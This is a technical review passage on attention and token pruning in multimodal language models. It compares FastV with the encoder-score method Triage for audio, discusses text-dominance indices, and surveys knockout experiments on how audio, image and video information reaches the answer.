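Pruning removes tokens to save computation, and it also works as a removal experiment. FastV, a well-known method for images, runs the first two layers and then discards the tokens that have received the least attention. Park and colleagues argue that pruning at this depth is safe if the discarded tokens already matter little, or if the first two layers have already determined which tokens later layers will use. They cite FastV's measurement that, after layer 2 of LLaVA, an image token receives 0.21 percent as much attention as a system-prompt token.

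Audio tokens still draw considerable attention at that point, and their order of importance changes substantially in later layers. In Qwen3-Omni, Park and colleagues ranked the tokens by the attention they received from the answer up to layer 2 and compared this with the ranking over all 48 layers. The rank correlation was only 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a related test on the same model, the 20 percent of audio tokens with the most attention at layer 2 included only 39 to 41 percent of those that ended up in the top 20 percent.

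However, the correlation was also 0.39 for video and only 0.46 for images, so the unsettled ranking in Qwen3-Omni is not specific to audio. The gap was larger in Phi-4, at 0.44 for audio and 0.68 for images, but the tasks also differed, since the model transcribed the audio and answered questions about the images. *OmniDrop* (2026) likewise found that text tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B attend broadly to audio and video in the early layers and become more selective only after the middle layers.

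Park and colleagues found a better ranking in the encoder's output. They fitted a linear score,

*s*ᵢ = *w*·*e*ᵢ + *b*,

where *e*ᵢ is the vector that the language model receives for audio token *i*. The score predicts how much attention the token will get from the other audio positions, summed over all layers and heads. On new recordings its rank correlation with the true values was at least 0.69 in 11 of 13 models. It failed in Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, where a small nonlinear network succeeded. The encoder's output therefore largely determines which audio tokens will attract attention, before the model sees the question.

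Deleting tokens showed that a token's score is related to how much the model uses it. In Voxtral, deleting the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores raised the word error rate by 53 percentage points more than deleting the same number of other tokens with matching loudness.

Their pruning method, Triage, uses this score. For transcription, it keeps the highest-scoring token in each of many equal time slots. For multiple-choice questions, it keeps the highest-scoring tokens, then prunes again at layer 2 using both the score and the attention observed so far. The figures below are percentages.

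| Model and measure | Tokens kept | Unpruned | Random | FastV | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, word errors | 50 | 1.1 | 42.9 | 35.4 | 6.0 |
| Voxtral, word errors | 35 | 2.0 | 62.7 | 75.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, correct answers | 35 | 87.0 | 72.3 | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| Voxtral, correct answers | 35 | 76.5 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 65.5 |

FastV did little better than random deletion on these tasks, and worse than random on Voxtral's transcripts. For transcription, the main reason may be that FastV leaves parts of the recording with no tokens. Like Triage, *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models* (2025) keeps tokens from every time slot, but it chooses them by the encoder's attention, which predicts the language model's attention poorly. In eight tests on Qwen models, its word error rate was higher than Triage's by a median of only 1.8 points. Covering the whole recording apparently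 matters more than choosing exactly the right token in each slot.

Part of the contrast with images may therefore come from the task, since a transcript needs every word while a question about a picture may depend on only one object. Zhang and colleagues report that FastV, keeping a third of an image's 576 tokens, lowered the score on a general benchmark from 64.09 to 63.06, and on questions about text in pictures from 46.11 to 38.43. Early pruning can also hurt performance on images when the answer depends on fine detail. A direct test would prune the tokens of the spoken and printed passages by the same proportion in one model and compare the loss of accuracy.

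### Text dominance

Studies of multimodal models often report text dominance, a tendency to give text more attention than its token count would suggest. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared it across several kinds of input. Their Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the attention per text token divided by the attention per non-text token:

MDI = (*A*ₜ/*N*ₜ) / (*A*ₒ/*N*ₒ),

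where *A* is the total attention from the generated words, *N* is the number of tokens, and the subscripts stand for text and other input. If 100 text tokens receive 60 percent of the attention and 900 audio tokens receive 40 percent, the index is 13.5. A second index divides text's share of attention by its share of tokens, which gives 0.6/0.1 = 6.

The table shows the MDI in the first two, middle two and last two layers.

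| Model and input | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 1.02 | 3.24 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech tokens repeated 10 times | 2.80 | 10.10 | 8.70 |

Text dominance looks much weaker for audio than for images, but the comparison uses different models, tasks and token counts. Wu and colleagues suspect that long, repetitive inputs dilute attention, and they tested this by repeating the audio tokens. If the total attention to audio stayed constant, using ten times as many tokens would raise the text dominance index tenfold, from 1.16 to 11.6. The measured value was 8.70, so the test mostly confirms that each token gets less attention when the same total is divided among more tokens.

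*AudioTETRIS* (2026) also measured attention in Qwen2-Audio. On read speech, audio made up 85.0 percent of the input tokens and received 76.9 percent of the attention in early layers, 46.7 percent in middle layers and 40.6 percent in late layers. These figures imply that the average non-audio token received 1.7 times as much attention as the average audio token in early layers and 8.3 times as much in late layers. The late-layer ratio is about seven times the 1.16 that Wu and colleagues reported for the same model family. The recordings and tasks differed, and the early-layer figure in *AudioTETRIS* seems to include attention between audio tokens. A single index value therefore does not describe how a model treats audio.

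Wu and colleagues' first-layer figures for speech also need some caution. If text dominates, the MDI for any one input must be larger than the second index. Their table gives 1.02 for the MDI and 1.32 for the second index, which is possible only if they averaged the two measures separately over inputs that varied widely.

A model with a high MDI can still use the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index reached 33.10, but image tokens together received 54.4 percent of the attention in the last layers. Wu and colleagues also sorted questions for LLaVA by MDI and removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30 to 10 percent in the group with the strongest text dominance and rose from 15 to 20 percent in the group with the weakest. The model therefore relied on images most where each image token received the least attention relative to text. However, the accuracies are all multiples of 5 percent, which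 would fit groups of 20 questions, so the drop may amount to four questions.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested how much audio models rely on text by blocking attention to either the written labels or the recordings in the prompt's worked examples. Blocking the labels generally hurt performance more, but blocking the recordings also made transcription much worse. The models therefore relied heavily on text but also used the sound.

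### Blocking attention to images and sounds

Knockout experiments can compare how audio and image information reaches a model's answer. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked attention to image tokens while a model described pictures. Blocking only the generated tokens' attention to the image still left descriptions with an F1 score of 0.4, but blocking the prompt tokens' attention made the model fail completely. Image information therefore passes through the prompt tokens to the generated tokens, much as audio information does in the question-answering experiments.

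The direct route matters for images as well. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) blocked the final token in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to the patches that showed an object. Blocking this in the middle to late layers noticeably reduced the model's ability to identify the object. As with audio, the route seems to depend on the task and on which positions researchers block.

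Suharitdamrong and colleagues made the closest comparison, because they blocked both inputs in the same models. They used questions that the models had answered correctly and measured the relative change in the answer's probability,

Δ*p* = (*p*(blocked) − *p*(original)) / *p*(original),

while blocking a path in seven neighbouring layers at a time. Both sound and video reached the answer through the question tokens, in the middle layers. Each contributed more when the question required it. For example, identifying what someone had said depended on both inputs, while recognizing an action depended mainly on the video.

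Blocking attention between video frames hurt performance on almost every task, but blocking it between separate stretches of audio had little effect. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the audio encoder has already combined sounds across time, while video frames still have to be connected in the language model. If so, a single image should resemble audio more than video does, because the image encoder can combine all the patches in advance.

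Audio and video tokens also become dispensable at similar depths. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, Suharitdamrong and colleagues deleted all audio and video tokens after layer 26 of 36, and accuracy on the speech questions fell only from 50.25 to 49.75 percent. *Stage-adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-modal LLMs* (Xin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, two of them from the Qwen family. Performance collapsed when the audio and visual tokens were removed in the first half of the layers, but hardly changed when they were removed after about 80 percent of the depth.

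These experiments show which routes a model needs. But as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, a drop in performance after knocking out a route does not establish how the model normally uses that route.

### Visual tokens that need little processing

Many image tokens can be removed before the language model processes them. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) sorted image tokens into three groups. Sink tokens and dead tokens are both nearly the same for every picture, but sink tokens attract attention while dead tokens attract little. The "alive" tokens, about 60 percent of the total, contain information about the particular picture. Removing the other 40 percent did not reduce performance. In LLaVA-1.5, removing only the sink tokens changed the average score from 52.7 to 52.8.

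Fan and colleagues also had the alive tokens skip attention and feedforward steps inside the language model, while text tokens could still attend to them. This made almost no difference on most tasks, including general questions and reading text in images, but performance fell on a few tasks that depend heavily on visual detail. The encoder and projector had evidently already done most of the processing these tokens needed, at least in the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL models tested.

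Attention is a partial guide to which image tokens to keep. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026), performance stayed stable when the researchers hid the 90 percent of image tokens that received the least attention from the text. Hiding the 10 percent that received the most cut performance on questions about written text by more than half. But *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed tokens systematically and found that many with high attention contributed little. A group of highly attended tokens can therefore be essential even if many of the tokens in it are not.

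Audio may allow a similar shortcut, since blocking attention between stretches of sound did little damage in Suharitdamrong and colleagues' experiments. However, they blocked only a few layers at a time and left the feedforward steps in place. A closer match to the image experiment would skip both attention and feedforward updates at the audio positions throughout the language model. The result would probably depend on the encoder. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder and turns the waveform into recognizable speech sounds in its first dozen layers, so it could hardly work without the updates in those layers.
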